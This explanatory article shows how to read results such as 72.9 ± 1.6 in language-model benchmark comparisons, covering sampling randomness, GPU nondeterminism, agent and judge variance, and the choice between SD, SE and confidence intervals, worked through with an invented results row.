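# Comparing a stochastic language model with fine-tuned baselines: repeated runs, reported spread and re-implemented baselines

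## What do the numbers in a results table such as 72.9 ± 1.6 stand for?

Researchers compare language models by giving each one the same test questions and counting the correct answers. In a table entry such as 72.9 ± 1.6, the first number is the average score over several runs. The second shows how much the scores varied between runs, though papers differ in which measure of spread they report. The table also gives a score for a baseline, an existing method used for comparison, and a paper bases its claim of improvement on the gap between that score and the new system's.

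### What a score counts

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) describe the usual procedure in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook. People label the correct answer to every question in a test set, run the system on all of them, and calculate the percentage it got right, which is its accuracy. The difference between two accuracies is measured in percentage points, often shortened to "points".

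Benchmarks differ greatly in size. MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge and reasoning, has 15,908 questions from 57 subject areas, so one more correct answer raises a score by less than a hundredth of a point. HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems used as an example in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), has only 164, so one more correct answer raises a score by 0.6 points. Some tasks, such as translation, have no single right answer, so researchers often have a second language model grade the answers using written instructions, which they call LLM-as-a-judge (LLM stands for large language model).

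Even a plain percentage can mean two things. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary of statistical guidance from the US standards agency, uses "benchmark accuracy" for performance on the particular questions in the benchmark and "generalized accuracy" for performance across the wider population of similar questions. Most readers care about the second, because they want to use a model on new problems. But evaluators often report a single accuracy figure without making clear which of the two they mean.

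### How a model produces an answer

A language model is a large neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To generate text, software picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, feeds the longer text back in, and repeats until it picks a special token that marks the end. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with the words "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four tokens. The model assigns 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". The software then draws at random with those probabilities, so it picks "all" about 44 times in 100.

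Each token becomes part of the text the model uses to compute the next probabilities. Two attempts at the same question may therefore differ at one early token and end with different answers, one right and one wrong.

Temperature is the setting that controls how random the draw is. The network first produces a raw score for each token, here 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5. If *u* is a token's raw score and *τ* the temperature, the token's probability is

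$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/\tau}}$$

At a temperature of 1 the division changes nothing. A lower temperature stretches the differences between the scores, and the likeliest token takes a growing share. A higher one squeezes them together. In the worked example of Jurafsky and Martin the four probabilities move like this:

| Temperature | "all" | "the" | "your" | "that" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
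| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

A temperature of 0 would mean dividing by zero, so the software instead picks the most likely token every time, which is called greedy decoding. In theory this makes the output fully repeatable, though some variation remains in practice. Greedy decoding tends to produce generic, repetitive text, so people usually run models at a temperature above 0.

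### Prompting and fine-tuning

There are two common ways to get a model to do a particular task, and results tables often set one against the other.

The first is to write a prompt, which contains instructions, possibly a few solved examples, and then the question. Prompting doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers inside the network that training sets, so whatever the model picks up from the examples is lost when the conversation ends. A prompted model is a language model that researchers use without training it on the task.

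Fine-tuning changes the weights of a model that has already learned from a great deal of general text by training it further on labelled examples of the task, which are inputs paired with their correct outputs. The starting point is often a fairly small model such as BERT, which turns text into numbers that a classifier can use to predict a label, rather than writing text itself. *StutterStigma-TR* (2026), a paper on detecting stigma about stuttering in Turkish texts, uses a typical baseline of this sort, a Turkish BERT called BERTurk that was fine-tuned on the paper's own labelled data. BERTurk averaged 73.23% on the three-class version of the task, and the paper's proposed model averaged 74.92%.

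In a results table, "fine-tuned baseline" nearly always means a model with extra training on the task that the benchmark tests. The term "fine-tuned" causes some confusion because developers also fine-tune chat models before release to make them follow instructions.

Training also involves random choices, such as the order in which the examples are used and the starting values of any newly added weights. A number called the training seed fixes those choices, so training again with a different seed produces a slightly different model.

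### A row from start to finish

Suppose a paper compares a prompted model with a fine-tuned baseline on a benchmark of 500 questions. The benchmark, the systems and all the scores here are invented. The authors put all 500 questions to the prompted model three times, and it scores 71.2, 73.0 and 74.4, which is 356, 365 and 372 correct answers. Each complete pass over the questions is one run. They then fine-tune the baseline three times with three training seeds and run each of the resulting models once. Those score 70.2, 70.8 and 71.4, or 351, 354 and 357 correct. The paper prints one row:

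| Benchmark | Prompted model | Fine-tuned baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Invented benchmark (500 questions) | 72.9 ± 1.6 | 70.8 ± 0.6 |

The 72.9 is the mean of the three runs: 71.2 + 73.0 + 74.4 = 218.6, and a third of that is 72.87.

The 1.6 is the standard deviation (SD), which measures how far single runs typically lie from their mean. The three runs here differ from the mean by −1.67, +0.13 and +1.53. Squaring these distances, so that negative ones do not cancel positive ones, gives 2.78, 0.02 and 2.35, which add up to 5.15. Dividing by 2, one less than the number of runs, gives 2.57, and the square root of that is 1.60. On the benchmark, a single run of this model typically scores about eight questions above or below its average.

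With three runs, the formula divides by 2 because the distances are measured from the mean of the same three scores, which is always closer to them than the true long-run average is. Dividing by 3 would therefore make the spread look too small on average. The result of dividing by one less than the number of runs is called the sample standard deviation. NumPy, the most common numerical library for Python, divides by the full number of runs unless the user changes a setting, which gives 1.3 for the same three scores. Two groups with identical data could therefore report 72.9 ± 1.6 and 72.9 ± 1.3. The difference between the two formulas is larger only with two runs, and with a hundred it would disappear in rounding.

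The number after the ± sign can also be a standard error (SE) or half the width of a confidence interval. The SE is the typical distance between an estimated mean and the true mean, which for repeated runs is the average that an endless series of runs would approach. A confidence interval is a range computed so that, over many repetitions of the experiment, it contains the true value at a stated rate, usually 95%. *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean* (Habibzadeh, 2025), an article for medical authors, explains that the SD describes the scatter of the data, while the SE describes the precision of the mean. A reader cannot tell from "± 1.6" alone which of the three quantities is meant.

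### What "averaged over three runs" can mean

The phrase leaves out which steps were repeated on each run and which were kept fixed, and there are at least five possibilities.

The spread may come from collecting the answers again from the same model, with the same prompt and questions, as with the prompted model in the invented row. *The Tell-Tale Norm* (2026), for example, ran every benchmark eight times and averaged the results. The SDs stayed below 5% on AIME, a mathematics competition with few questions, below 2% on GPQA, a science test, and below 0.5% on everything else. *QuantEval* (2026), a benchmark of financial tasks, ran three models three times each at a temperature of 0.7. The SD was under one point for question answering and reasoning, but reached 2.6 points for the share of generated trading programs that would run at all. An SD of 1.6 on 500 questions is therefore not unusual.

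Fine-tuned models are normally trained several times, as the baseline in the invented row was. *StutterStigma-TR* reports averages over three seeds on one fixed set of test texts. It also trains its final model with 20 seeds, and cautions that this measures sensitivity to randomness in training and is not validation on independent data. Once training is finished, a fine-tuned model usually needs only one pass over the questions. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Classify Pull Request-Issue Alignments* (2026) ran its small fine-tuned classifiers once per test item because their output could not vary. It queried GPT-4o, a commercial model that it had also fine-tuned, four times per item and kept the most frequent label, which produces a majority vote but no spread.

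A third possibility is that the prompt varied between runs. Two wordings of the same instruction can produce different scores, so *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) treats wording as a nuisance source, something that affects the result but isn't under study. It recommends publishing the exact prompt and measuring the effect of rewording whenever the conclusion might depend on it. A paper that measures this effect may report a mean over three wordings, each run once.

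Results can also vary with the choice of examples, either the solved ones in a prompt or the labelled ones used for training. A single seed can affect this choice and several other things at once. *Low-Rank Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models with Fixed-Token Bases* (2026), which concerns models that handle images and text together, used seeds 1, 2 and 3. Depending on which files the program had already stored, the seed could affect the draw of training examples, the starting values of the prompt, the order of training and the random alterations to the training images. Some of the paper's summary figures pool 21 results from different datasets and seeds. Their SD includes the differences between datasets, and the paper warns against reading it as the spread between three seeds.

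The last source of variation is grading. A language model acting as judge may grade the same answer differently on a second reading. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from NAAIMES, a network of nine countries and the European Union, recommends that evaluators pay particular attention to such graders. Authors could have one set of answers graded three times, but they probably more often collect new answers and new grades together, so the ± includes variation from both.

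NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has authors fill in a checklist, reproduced in *FindStatBench* (2026), that requires them to state which sources of variation their error bars capture and whether the bars show the SD or the SE. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) answers in one line that it reports the mean ± 1 SD over three random seeds, with data order and subsampling (the choice of which part of the data to use) varying between them. A similar one-line caption would settle most of the ambiguity in the invented row, where one ± covers fresh answers from a single model and the other covers three separately trained models.

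### The 2.1-point lead

It is unclear whether the lead of 2.1 points in this row is real. It comes to about ten questions out of 500, and it is not much larger than the 1.6 beside the prompted model's score. *QuantEval* could disregard its SDs because the best and worst models it discusses were more than 50 points apart. Here, another three runs or another 500 questions might shrink the lead noticeably. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a plain-language companion to Miller's paper, opens with the concern that the winning model may simply have been lucky with the questions on the benchmark.

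The comparison may also be unfair to the baseline. It may have been trained too briefly, with settings that suit a different task, or with a mistake made in rewriting someone else's code. The ± does not measure any of these problems. If the same mistake affected all three seeds, the baseline would score too low every time, and the 0.6 after its average would still look reassuringly small.

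## Why does the same model score differently from run to run?

The prompted model in the invented row correctly answered 356, 365 and 372 of the same 500 questions in three runs with the same weights and prompt. The most obvious cause is random token sampling. But scores still differ when the software always picks the most likely token, because the network's arithmetic varies between runs. When models work as agents, the computers they act on add further variation. An automatic judge also adds some.

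### Random drawing of tokens

A model that draws its tokens at random has a certain chance of getting each question right. For an easy question that chance may be close to 100%, and for a hopeless one close to zero. Neither kind does much to move the score between runs, so the spread comes from the questions in between. If *p* is the chance of a right answer to question *i*, and luck on one question does not affect the others, the SD of a run's accuracy over *n* questions is

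$$\mathrm{SD} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(1-p_i)}$$

Suppose a model always gets 300 of the 500 questions right, always gets 71 wrong, and has an even chance on the other 129. Its average score will be 72.9%, with an SD of 5.7 questions, or 1.1 points. If it instead had a 72.9% chance on every question, the average would be the same but the SD would be 2.0 points, the most that independent draws can produce at that average. The SD of 1.6 points in the invented row lies between these two values, so random sampling is enough to explain it.

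The draws come from a random-number generator, which produces the same numbers each time if researchers fix its seed. Three runs with the same seed should therefore give identical results. In practice the results often differ, for the same reasons that runs differ at temperature 0.

### Differences that remain at temperature 0

Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, ran five models ten times on each of eight multiple-choice tasks, with the temperature set to 0 and the seed fixed. On some tasks the best and worst of the ten runs were 5 to 15 points apart. On 100 college mathematics questions, GPT-4o gave the same final answer in all ten runs for only half of the questions, and it did not write identical text in all ten runs for any question.

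The cause is the way computers store numbers. A computer stores a floating-point number as a fixed number of significant digits plus the position of the decimal point. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He and colleagues, Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) illustrates this with numbers that have three significant digits. Adding 1230 and 23.4 gives 1253.4, but the computer stores 1250 and loses the remaining 3.4.

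Rounding makes the order of addition matter. If a computer kept only three significant digits after each step, adding 1230 + 4 + 4 from left to right would give 1234, which rounds to 1230, and adding the second 4 would give 1230 again. Adding the two 4s first would give 8, and 1230 + 8 is 1238, which rounds to 1240. Real computers work in binary and keep more digits, but the effect is the same. Thinking Machines Lab added up one list of eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

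Language models are especially prone to rounding error because people usually run them in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant decimal digits. The older 32-bit format, FP32, keeps about seven. A model computes each token's raw score through many long sums, rounding the result at each step.

The order changes because a GPU, the type of chip that runs most language models, has many cores working at once. To add 100 numbers, the software can use one core, or it can split the list into five groups of twenty, give each group to a different core, and add the five subtotals. Both methods are correct, but they round at different points.

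The software decides whether to split a sum across cores based on how much other work there is. A server handles requests from several users together, in a batch. When the batch is large, each core can compute a whole sum and all the cores stay busy. When it is small, some cores would sit idle, so the software splits the sums. The rounding in one user's answer therefore depends on how many other people are using the server.

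Explanations differ on what determines the order of operations. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) attributes it to thread scheduling, meaning that it depends on which parallel piece of work runs when. Thinking Machines Lab calls this common explanation incomplete. It multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same bits each time, and it points out that computing a language model's output normally involves no step whose order depends on which core finishes first. On this account, a server that received exactly the same requests, grouped in the same way, would return identical outputs. Atil and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B gave identical results on their own GPUs without the usual techniques for serving many requests quickly, which fits this explanation.

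Changing the hardware also changes the rounding, because the software splits sums differently for different GPU designs and matrix-multiplication circuits round differently from one generation to the next. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran three models at temperature 0 on three types of Nvidia GPU. Depending on the model and benchmark, between 31% and 100% of the problems got different text on at least two of the GPUs. On a single type of GPU, up to 25% of repeated answers differed because the problems were in different batches.

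#### How one token changes the rest

Rounding errors are tiny, so they matter only when the two likeliest tokens have nearly equal probabilities. Cooper and colleagues measured the gap between the top two tokens at 2.6 million positions. The gap was usually large, but at about 1% of positions the top token was no more than about 10% likelier than the runner-up. Moving to another GPU typically changed the ratio of their probabilities by about 6%. An answer of 1,000 tokens therefore has around ten positions where rounding could change which token is likeliest. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, "know" was likelier than "have" in one setup (49.75% to 43.91%), but "have" was slightly likelier in another (46.65% to 46.64%).

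Once the model picks a different token, the rest of the answer can change, just as it can after a random draw. Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model 1,000 times, at temperature 0, to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's place of birth. There, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City", and later splits divided them further.

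Yuan and colleagues measured how this affects benchmark scores. They ran four models at temperature 0 in 12 setups, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. On MATH500, a set of 500 math problems, the SD of the scores across the setups was between 0.8 and 1.6 points in BF16, about as large as the spread in the invented row. In FP32 it was at most 0.23. The largest SD, 9.15 points, came from a reasoning model on the AIME 2024 competition, which has only 30 problems, so one answer moves the score by 3.3 points. Reasoning models write long answers and often have two tokens close to a tie. More than 90% of that model's MATH500 answers diverged somewhere in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32.

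These figures compare different setups, so a group that does all its runs on one machine should see less variation from this source. They are more relevant to a reader trying to reproduce a published score on other hardware.

Some differences at temperature 0 arise simply because the prompt changed. Cooper and colleagues found that the standard prompt template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date. When their tests ran past midnight, the prompt changed slightly, and up to 37.6% of problems that should have matched across GPUs appeared to diverge. They fixed the date before taking their measurements.

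### What reproducible answers cost

Splitting the sums the same way at every batch size, which programmers call batch invariance, removes the variation between batches. With this change, all 1,000 of Thinking Machines Lab's answers were identical, but the software ran slower. In a test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds normally and 42 seconds with a tuned batch-invariant version.

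The two best-known open-source programs for serving language models, vLLM and SGLang, now offer reproducible output as an option. According to vLLM's *Reproducibility* documentation page, results are not reproducible by default, for the sake of speed, and even the reproducible settings work only on the same hardware and vLLM version. SGLang has had a launch setting for deterministic output since version 0.5.3. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% with the setting's two faster options. In its tests, 50 trials of a prompt gave as many as 18 different outputs in normal mode and one in deterministic mode. The setting also works above temperature 0, where each request can have its own seed.

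Neither vLLM nor SGLang gives reproducible results on every model, even in its reproducible mode. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested vLLM 0.28.0 and SGLang 0.5.19 by changing the batch, the way the software split long prompts, and the reuse of earlier calculations, and checking whether the raw scores for the next token stayed identical bit for bit. With Llama3.1-8B, vLLM's reproducible mode matched every time, as did one of two versions of SGLang's. With Gemma3-4B, both programs produced mismatches under every kind of change. A mismatch can change the answer when two tokens have close scores. Qin and colleagues' own program passed all 5,488 comparisons and generated text 1.4 to 3.2 times as fast as vLLM's reproducible mode, but more slowly than the ordinary modes.

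Getting the same answers on different types of GPU is harder. Running everything in FP32 removes most of the differences but, according to Yuan and colleagues, doubles the memory and time needed. Cooper and colleagues fixed the order of addition for the largest part of the calculation. The three GPUs then produced identical text on every problem in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, and differed on one problem in the twelfth.

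Commercial services have less reason to make their output reproducible. *LLM-42* (2026) measured a 56% drop in a server's throughput when a single request that needed reproducible answers joined a batch, because the whole batch had to use the slower method. People who use a hosted model also can't control changes to the service. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) points out that the model version, load and routing can all change during an experiment.

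Reproducible answers are useful for checking results, but they do not make a score more accurate. A group that runs its model three times at temperature 0 on a perfectly repeatable setup will get the same score each time and can report an SD of 0. Another group running the same model on a different GPU could get a different score, also with an SD of 0. On AIME 2024, Yuan and colleagues' reasoning model would probably produce many pairs of such scores that differ by several points.

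### Agents

An agent is a language model that works in a loop. It writes a command, a program called the scaffold runs it, and the output is added to the text from which the model generates its next step. A small difference early in a run can lead the agent to open a different file, after which it works with different information.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports the largest test of how much scores vary from run to run. The study used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems from GitHub in which automated tests check the agent's fix. It covered three models, each with two scaffolds, at the developers' recommended temperature and at 0. Ten runs of each of these 12 settings produced 60,000 attempts. The table gives the mean and SD of the percentage of problems solved.

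| Model and scaffold | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 16.4 ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4 ± 1.5 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 63.8 ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9 ± 1.5 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the setting. Most papers report a single run of an agent, which here could have given any score between the best and the worst.

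Setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce the SD in any of the six pairs, and in four of them the SD was higher. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of an SD, so this is good evidence that temperature 0 doesn't make scores stable, but only weak evidence that it makes them less stable. Temperature 0 also lowered DeepSWE-preview's score by 11 points with one scaffold and 15 with the other. A group that chooses temperature 0 to remove noise may therefore be measuring a weaker system than the one people use.

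Bjarnason and colleagues also found that two attempts at the same problem nearly always first differed within the first 1% of the text. For DeepSWE-preview with the nano-agent scaffold, the median first difference was at the 5th token at the recommended temperature and the 56th at temperature 0. An attempt can run to many thousands of tokens, so the later difference at temperature 0 mattered little.

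One example involves Django, a widely used toolkit for building websites. The task was to change its Paginator class, which splits long lists into pages, so that programs could loop over the pages directly. Qwen3-32B tried this twice at temperature 0, and the two attempts were identical for the first 93 tokens and differed at the 94th. In one, the model wrote that it would search for the Paginator class, then searched a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and broke the program. In the other, it wrote that it would check the Django source code, then searched a whole directory, found the right place and solved the task.

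Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka studied a single task, in which agents had to improve a program that predicts whether flights will leave late. They scored each program on a million flights that the agents had not seen, using AUC, the chance that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. They ran six combinations of agent and model 52 times each. The typical SD between runs of the same combination was 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst combinations' averages. Running a finished program again changed its score by only about 0.0002, so nearly all the variation came from differences between the programs the agents wrote.

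### The computer the agent works on

An agent's score can also depend on the memory and processing power of the computer it works on. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026) describes a test on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic had enforced these amounts strictly, shutting a task down as soon as it went over, and noticed that its scores did not match the official leaderboard.

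Anthropic then ran the same Claude model on the same tasks in six setups, from strict limits to none. Infrastructure errors, which are failures caused by the computer rather than the agent's work, fell from 5.8% of tasks to 0.5%. The success rate was 6 points higher without limits than with strict ones.

Fewer crashes explain only part of the gain. When Anthropic allowed three times the recommended resources, infrastructure errors fell to 2.1%, but the success rate changed no more than chance would explain. Most of the tasks that had crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the limits cut errors by another 1.6 percentage points, yet success rose by almost 4 points. The agent could now use methods that need a lot of memory, such as installing large software packages. In one task that requires fitting a statistical model, some language models start by installing standard data-science tools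 and run out of memory before writing any of the solution, while others write the mathematics themselves and stay within the limit.

Memory limits therefore cause two kinds of error. A brief spike in memory use that kills a task is random, and its effect shrinks when researchers average several runs. A limit that rules out a whole approach causes bias, an error that pushes every run in the same direction. If a group runs its agent ten times under strict limits, all ten scores will be lower than they would be with more memory, and the SD between them will not reflect the error. The bias can also favour one model over another, since models differ in the methods they try first. Researchers have to change the setup to find this bias, as Anthropic did.

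The effect of extra memory varies by benchmark. On 227 SWE-bench problems, which need less memory, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. Anthropic also noticed that scores seemed to change with the time of day, possibly because its servers respond more slowly when they are busy, but it did not measure this. It advises readers to be sceptical of leads under 3 points on such leaderboards unless they know the setups match.

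### The judge

*MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured how inconsistent a language-model judge was, separately from how much the agent varied. The benchmark has 258 tasks in which an agent must use images and software tools to help a simulated user. Claude 4.5 Sonnet reads the record of each attempt and decides whether the agent succeeded.

One study ran two agents through the whole benchmark three times. The SD of the success rate was 1.21 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.70 for Kimi 2.6. The study then had the judge score one set of records from each agent three times. The SDs from judging alone were 0.95 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.79 for Kimi 2.6.

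In a full rerun the judge also marks the answers again, so the rerun's spread should include the judge's. If the agent's and the judge's variations are independent, their variances (the squares of the SDs) add up. For GPT-5.4, subtracting the judge's variance leaves an SD of about 0.75 points for the agent itself, slightly less than the judge's. This subtraction does not work for Kimi 2.6, because the judge alone appears to vary more than the judge and the agent together. Three runs are too few to measure an SD that closely, but the figures suggest that the judge accounts for a good part of the run-to-run variation on this benchmark.

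The choice of judge affects the score more than a single judge's inconsistency does. Claude 4.5 Opus, the best agent, scored 48.8% with Sonnet as the judge, 53.5% with Gemini 3.0 Flash and 58.5% with a large Qwen model. Three human experts marked 100 of the records and passed 44 by majority vote, while Sonnet passed 34, so Sonnet was too strict. Marking the records again with Sonnet would not have revealed this strictness.

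The agents ranked in nearly the same order under all three judges, but the gaps between them changed. GPT-5.4 and Kimi 2.6 tied at 41.5% when Sonnet was the judge, while Kimi 2.6 led by about 4 points under each of the other two judges.

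## What should follow the ± sign, and how much can three runs show?

In the invented paper, three runs of the prompted model score 71.2, 73.0 and 74.4, with a mean of 72.9. The one number after the ± sign could correctly be 1.6 (the SD), 0.9 (the SE), 4.0 (half the width of a 95% confidence interval for the mean) or 8.0 (half the width of a 95% prediction interval, a range that should contain the score of one further run).

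### Four numbers from the same three runs

Here *s* is the SD, *n* is the number of runs, and *t* is a multiplier that depends on *n*.

| Quantity | Formula | Prompted model | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD | $s$ | 1.6 | how far single runs typically lie from their mean |
| SE | $s/\sqrt{n}$ | 0.93 | how far a three-run mean typically lies from the long-run average |
| 95% confidence interval | $\pm\, t\,s/\sqrt{n}$ | ±4.0 (68.9 to 76.9) | a range for the long-run average |
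| 95% prediction interval | $\pm\, t\,s\sqrt{1+1/n}$ | ±8.0 (64.9 to 80.8) | a range for the next run |

With a great many runs, *t* is 1.96, because 95% of a normal (bell-shaped) distribution lies within 1.96 SDs of its mean. But three runs give only a rough estimate of the SD, and when the scores happen to fall close together, the interval is too narrow. Student's t-distribution compensates with a larger multiplier, which is 4.30 for three runs, 2.78 for five and 2.26 for ten. Using 1.96 with three runs would give ±1.8, and intervals calculated that way contain the true mean only about 81% of the time.

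The prediction interval is wider because it includes both the scatter of the next run around the long-run average (the 1 under the square root) and the uncertainty in the estimate of that average (the 1/*n*). More runs shrink the confidence interval towards zero, but the prediction interval never gets much narrower than two SDs either side of the mean.

The prediction interval is the range to use when checking whether a published score reproduces. Suppose a second group runs the prompted model once and gets 69.0. That score is well inside the interval, though a reader who sees "± 0.9" may suspect a mistake because 69.0 is more than four SEs below 72.9. If the second group instead averages three runs, the 1 under the square root becomes 1/3, and the two groups' means should fall within 5.6 points of each other.

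The formulas for the two intervals assume that run scores follow a normal distribution. Bjarnason and colleagues tested this on their 12 sets of ten agent runs, and 11 showed no significant departure. Ten runs are too few to detect a mild departure, but a score that adds up results on hundreds of mostly independent questions should be close to normal anyway. All four numbers describe repeated runs on the same 500 questions, so they leave out data noise, the variation that comes from which questions the benchmark contains.

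### Arguments for each convention

The SD describes how much the system's results vary between runs. It doesn't shrink as authors add runs, so readers can compare SDs from papers that used different numbers of runs. Anyone who knows *n* can also calculate the other three quantities from it. However, readers tend to mistake it for the uncertainty of the mean.

The SE measures the uncertainty in a mean and is the starting point for comparing two means, but people overinterpret it. Motulsky (2014), in *Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics*, points out that the mean ± one SE is a 68% confidence interval when the sample is large, but only a 58% interval when *n* is 3. Medical research has not settled on the SD or the SE either. According to Habibzadeh, clinical articles mostly report the SD and basic-science papers the SE, and journal editors have argued about the choice for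 years.

Arawjo's *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* recommends that AI developers plot 95% intervals by default, because viewers treat bars of one SE as if they were nearly certain to contain the true value. Arawjo found only one organization, the evaluator METR, that did so. Google DeepMind plotted SEs for a mathematics system, Scale AI's leaderboard printed a ± without a label, and Anthropic described how it had computed its bars but not what they showed. Unlike a bare SE, a 95% interval also accounts for the imprecision of an SD estimated from a few runs, because it multiplies the SE by *t*, which is larger when there are fewer runs. But an interval of ±4.0 looks much worse in a table than an SE of ±0.9, so authors with three runs have little incentive to report the interval.

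In its 2026 checklist, NeurIPS accepts error bars of one SD or one SE if they are labelled. If the errors have not been checked for normality, it prefers bars of two SDs or two SEs to a "96% CI".

In *Standard error of what now*, Recht (2025), a machine-learning researcher, doubts that any of this helps. Recht traces how a single NeurIPS question about error bars in 2021 grew into a long paragraph of rules by 2024, and complains that nobody has shown that the rules improve papers. When a test has 15 hard mathematics problems, Recht would skip the statistics and look at the answers, because a machine that solves even one of them is interesting. That is a good argument when a paper claims that a model can do something at all, but it is much weaker when the paper claims a lead of 2.1 points, because nobody can judge that lead without knowing how much scores vary from run to run.

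Motulsky recommends showing variability by presenting the raw data. This is easy with three runs, because "71.2, 73.0, 74.4" takes little more space than "72.9 ± 1.6" and lets a reader calculate all four quantities.

### How well three runs measure the spread

An SD from three runs is itself a very rough estimate. A 95% confidence interval for the true SD runs from 0.52 to 6.3 times the observed one, so for the prompted model it runs from 0.8 to 10 points. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) gives a handy approximation for the relative error of an SD estimated from *R* runs:

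$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2(R-1)}}$$

This comes to 27% for the eight runs which that benchmark uses, and 50% for three.

| Runs | Half-width of 95% interval for the mean | 95% interval for the true SD |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 × SD | 0.52 to 6.3 × SD |
| 5 | 1.2 × SD | 0.60 to 2.9 × SD |
| 10 | 0.72 × SD | 0.69 to 1.8 × SD |
| 30 | 0.37 × SD | 0.80 to 1.3 × SD |

Three runs of each system are too few to show that the baseline in the invented row, with an SD of 0.6, is steadier than the prompted model, with an SD of 1.6. If the two had the same true SD, they would still produce a ratio at least this lopsided about one time in four. Comparing spreads takes many more runs. *ReasonBENCH* (2025), a benchmark of how unstable reasoning methods are, ran every configuration 30 times, more than three times the minimum it calculated for showing that an SD of 0.04 (four points out of 100) exceeds a threshold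 of 0.021.

By default, NumPy divides by *n* when computing the SD, while pandas, PyTorch and the statistics language R divide by *n* − 1. With three runs, NumPy's SD is 18% smaller, and the SE and both intervals shrink with it, so a paper should name the formula, or at least the software. Dividing by *n* − 1 makes the squared SD correct on average, but with three normally distributed scores the SD itself is still about 11% too low on average.

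#### Using the individual questions

Authors who kept the answers to every question can do much better. If a question came out right in some of the three runs and wrong in others, it contributed to the spread. If *D* questions came out mixed in this way, and luck on one question does not affect another, then the SD of a run's score, counted in questions, is about

$$\sqrt{D/3}$$

A model with an even chance on each of 129 questions and a fixed result on the other 371 has a true SD of 5.7 questions. Over three runs, about 97 of the 129 would have mixed results, which gives an estimated SD of √(97/3), or 5.7. With that many mixed questions, the estimate is typically within about 5% of the truth, whereas an SD calculated from three totals is typically within about 50%. Zhou (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, similarly found that two or three runs were enough to estimate how much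 of the variation came from repeated attempts and how much from differences between problems. The study used 16 models, each of which attempted 99 programming problems five times with each of two prompts.

Because the prompted model answers each question independently, its SD also can't exceed 2.0 points. That rules out most of the range from 0.8 to 10, and a 95% interval for the mean doesn't need to be wider than about ±2.3. The t-formula gives a wider interval, ±4.0, because it uses only the three totals.

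However, a single event may affect a whole run. A provider might update its model between the second and third runs, or an overloaded server might cut off many answers in the same hour. An SD calculated from the runs' total scores includes such shifts, but one calculated from mixed questions (those answered correctly in some runs and incorrectly in others) mostly misses them. If the total scores vary far more than expected from the mixed questions, the authors should look for a change in the setup.

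### Reporting the best run

Some authors run a system several times and report only the highest score. For normally distributed scores, the best of three runs is on average 0.85 SDs above the mean, the best of five 1.16 and the best of ten 1.54. With an SD of 1.5 points, reporting the best of ten runs overstates a system's mean score by about 2.3 points on average, which is more than the lead in the invented row.

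If the invented paper reported the prompted model's best run beside the baseline's mean, the lead would grow from 2.1 points to 3.6. Reporting the best run of both systems would not fix the problem, because it favors the system that varies more. If two systems had the same true mean but SDs of 1.6 and 0.6, their best-of-three scores would differ by about 0.85 points on average.

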